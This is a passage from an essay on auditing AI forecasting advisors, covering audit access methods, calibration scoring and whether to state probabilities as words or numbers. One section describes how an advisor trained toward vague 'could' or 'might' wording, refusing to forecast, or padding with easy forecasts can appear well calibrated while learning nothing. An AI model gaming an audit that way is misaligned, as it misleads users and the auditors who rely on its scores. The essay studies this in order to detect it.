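An outside auditor usually cannot read users' conversations, and most users would not want the auditor to. The auditor could instead use test accounts, ask users to donate conversations, or have the developer extract forecasts internally. Test accounts protect privacy and work without the developer's help, but they cover only questions that the auditor thought to ask. Donors are volunteers and may choose conversations that impressed or annoyed them. If the developer extracts the forecasts, the audit covers real use, but outsiders have to trust the company under audit.

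A combination of methods seems best. The developer could run the auditor's extraction program, remove personal details, and release the event, wording, date and version for each forecast. A few outsiders bound by confidentiality could check a random sample against the original conversations. They should also rescore some forecasts from the raw log, since World Monitor's software did not follow its published method. Test accounts would provide a separate check, because a large difference between their results and the developer's would need explaining.

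### How an audit can reward vagueness

Suppose an advisor makes 100 forecasts. Half are on familiar subjects, where it gives events a 90% chance and 90% happen. The rest are on harder subjects, where its wording implies an 80% chance but only 60% happen. The average gap between forecast and frequency is 10 points. The developer then trains the advisor to say that the harder events "could" or "might" happen. An auditor who scores only clear claims will leave out these forecasts and find the advisor perfectly calibrated, although it hasn't learned anything about the harder subjects.

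Auditors can report coverage, the share of forecasts they could score, beside calibration. Here coverage falls from 100% to 50%, which shows readers that calibration improved because fewer forecasts could be scored.

Some retreat to "could" and "might" is reasonable when an advisor has no basis for a forecast. To distinguish this from evasion, the auditor can calculate a second Brier score that treats every "could" and "might" as 50%, as Mandel and Barnes did. The advisor's score would then be 0.17 instead of 0.09, which is still better than the 0.185 it got with its overconfident 80% forecasts. But if it had given the harder events their correct chance of 60%, it would have scored 0.165. Under this rule, the best policy is for the advisor to give its best estimate, even if that is only slightly better than a guess.

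Developers could still game coverage. An advisor that refuses to discuss the future makes no vague forecasts, so the auditor should also report how many of the users' questions about the future received a scorable forecast. An advisor could also add easy forecasts, such as that a stable government will probably survive the week. Comparing its forecasts with the base rate for each subject limits the benefit of doing this. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison within categories of questions, to test whether a model does better than a forecast that ignores the content of each question.

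People use vague language strategically. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, told 500 people the chance of drawing a red ball from a box and had them describe it to a partner, who then guessed the chance. When the people describing the chance earned more for an accurate guess, 14% preferred words to a number. When they earned more for a high or a low guess, that share rose by 25 percentage points. In a second experiment, academic researchers told government policymakers how large an effect a research paper had found, and an incentive to exaggerate raised the use of words by 29 percentage points.

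The senders misled their partners, whose average guess was 22.7 points higher when the sender earned more for a high guess than when the sender earned more for a low one. Partners who knew about the incentive still didn't correct for it enough. Thaler and colleagues think that words appeal to such senders because a sender can defend "probable" when the true chance is 57%, while "66%" would be a lie.

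If a developer rewards answers that users like, or uses an audit score that ignores vague claims, training may give an AI advisor the same habit of favouring "might", even if the advisor has no motive and nobody planned it. The experiments with people don't show that this happens in models, but an auditor can look for it by comparing coverage between versions.

### Whether advisors should state numbers

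If advisors gave a probability with every forecast, auditors would no longer need a table to convert words into probabilities. But the advice is for users, and the evidence is mixed on whether stated probabilities suit them.

Dhami and Mandel's *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* reviews the research and favours exact numbers for decisions with serious consequences. Most people prefer to receive uncertainty in numbers, even though most prefer to express it in words. People also average and multiply probabilities more accurately when they get numbers. Users who are bad at mathematics also have more trouble interpreting probability words, so giving them words instead would not remove the difficulty. A number also makes the advisor accountable, because nobody can later argue about what it meant.

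Probability words may also steer decisions. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) found that words convey an implicit recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers convey a probability more clearly than a recommendation. An importer who reads that a strike is "unlikely" may take this as advice not to pay for early shipping. That advice could be fine for a company with a full warehouse but disastrous for one that a late shipment would bankrupt. If the advisor gives a 20% chance instead, each company can weigh that risk against what it would lose.

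The main argument against numbers is false precision. "A 73% chance" suggests that the advisor can tell 73% from 70%, which few forecasters can. Rounding to the nearest 5% or 10% deals with much of this, and Friedman and colleagues' experiment suggests that ordinary forecasters lose little accuracy by it. A range such as 15–25% also looks less precise, but it may lead people to put off a decision. In one experiment that Dhami and Mandel describe, nearly half of the people who saw a range waited for more information even though delay was costly. An importer who did the same could miss the last cheap shipping slots.

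Users also disagree about what a percentage means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users, most of whom preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence". Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. An advisor can avoid some of this confusion by stating the probability of the event ("There is a 20% chance of a strike") instead of its confidence in the answer ("I am 80% confident in this answer").

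Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American users a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Percentages drew the lowest initial trust, significantly below simple confidence labels, but the difference was small and disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Lower trust isn't necessarily a drawback, since half the answers were wrong. More worryingly, people made little use of the stated confidence. Across formats, answers marked high confidence scored 3.77 out of 5 for perceived accuracy and those marked low confidence scored 3.62, although the corresponding percentages were 85% and 30%. None of the answers were forecasts, and users might pay more attention to the chance of a future event.

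Using numbers does not reliably protect an advisor's reputation. Collins and Mandel found that when an event given a low probability happened, forecasters kept more credibility if they had used a number. When the event didn't happen, forecasters who had used words had more credibility. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference.

One compromise is a word followed by a number, such as "unlikely (20%)". In one study that Dhami and Mandel cite, putting the official range in brackets raised agreement with the IPCC's scale from 28% to 54%, but nearly half of the interpretations still fell outside the official meaning. A range that defines a word gives the user less information than a forecast for the event itself, so an advisor should write "unlikely, about 20%" instead of "unlikely (20–45%)".

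A probability word still affects readers when a number accompanies it. Dhami and Mandel report that patients who read a word with a figure, such as "common" with "1 in 10", expected more side effects from cancer treatment than patients who read the figure alone. Forecasters who wrote the word first also lost more credibility after an error than those who wrote the number first. This favours putting the number first in forecasts that affect a decision, as in "about a 20% chance, so a strike is unlikely". In casual conversation, where little depends on the answer, a word is probably enough.

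The developer of an advisor could directly test how users read its forecasts by randomly showing them "unlikely", "20%", "unlikely (20%)" or "20%, so unlikely" in otherwise identical answers. If the probabilities users report have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about 250 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two versions' averages. The developer should also ask users what they would do, because two versions with the same average could still lead different numbers of importers to pay for early shipping.
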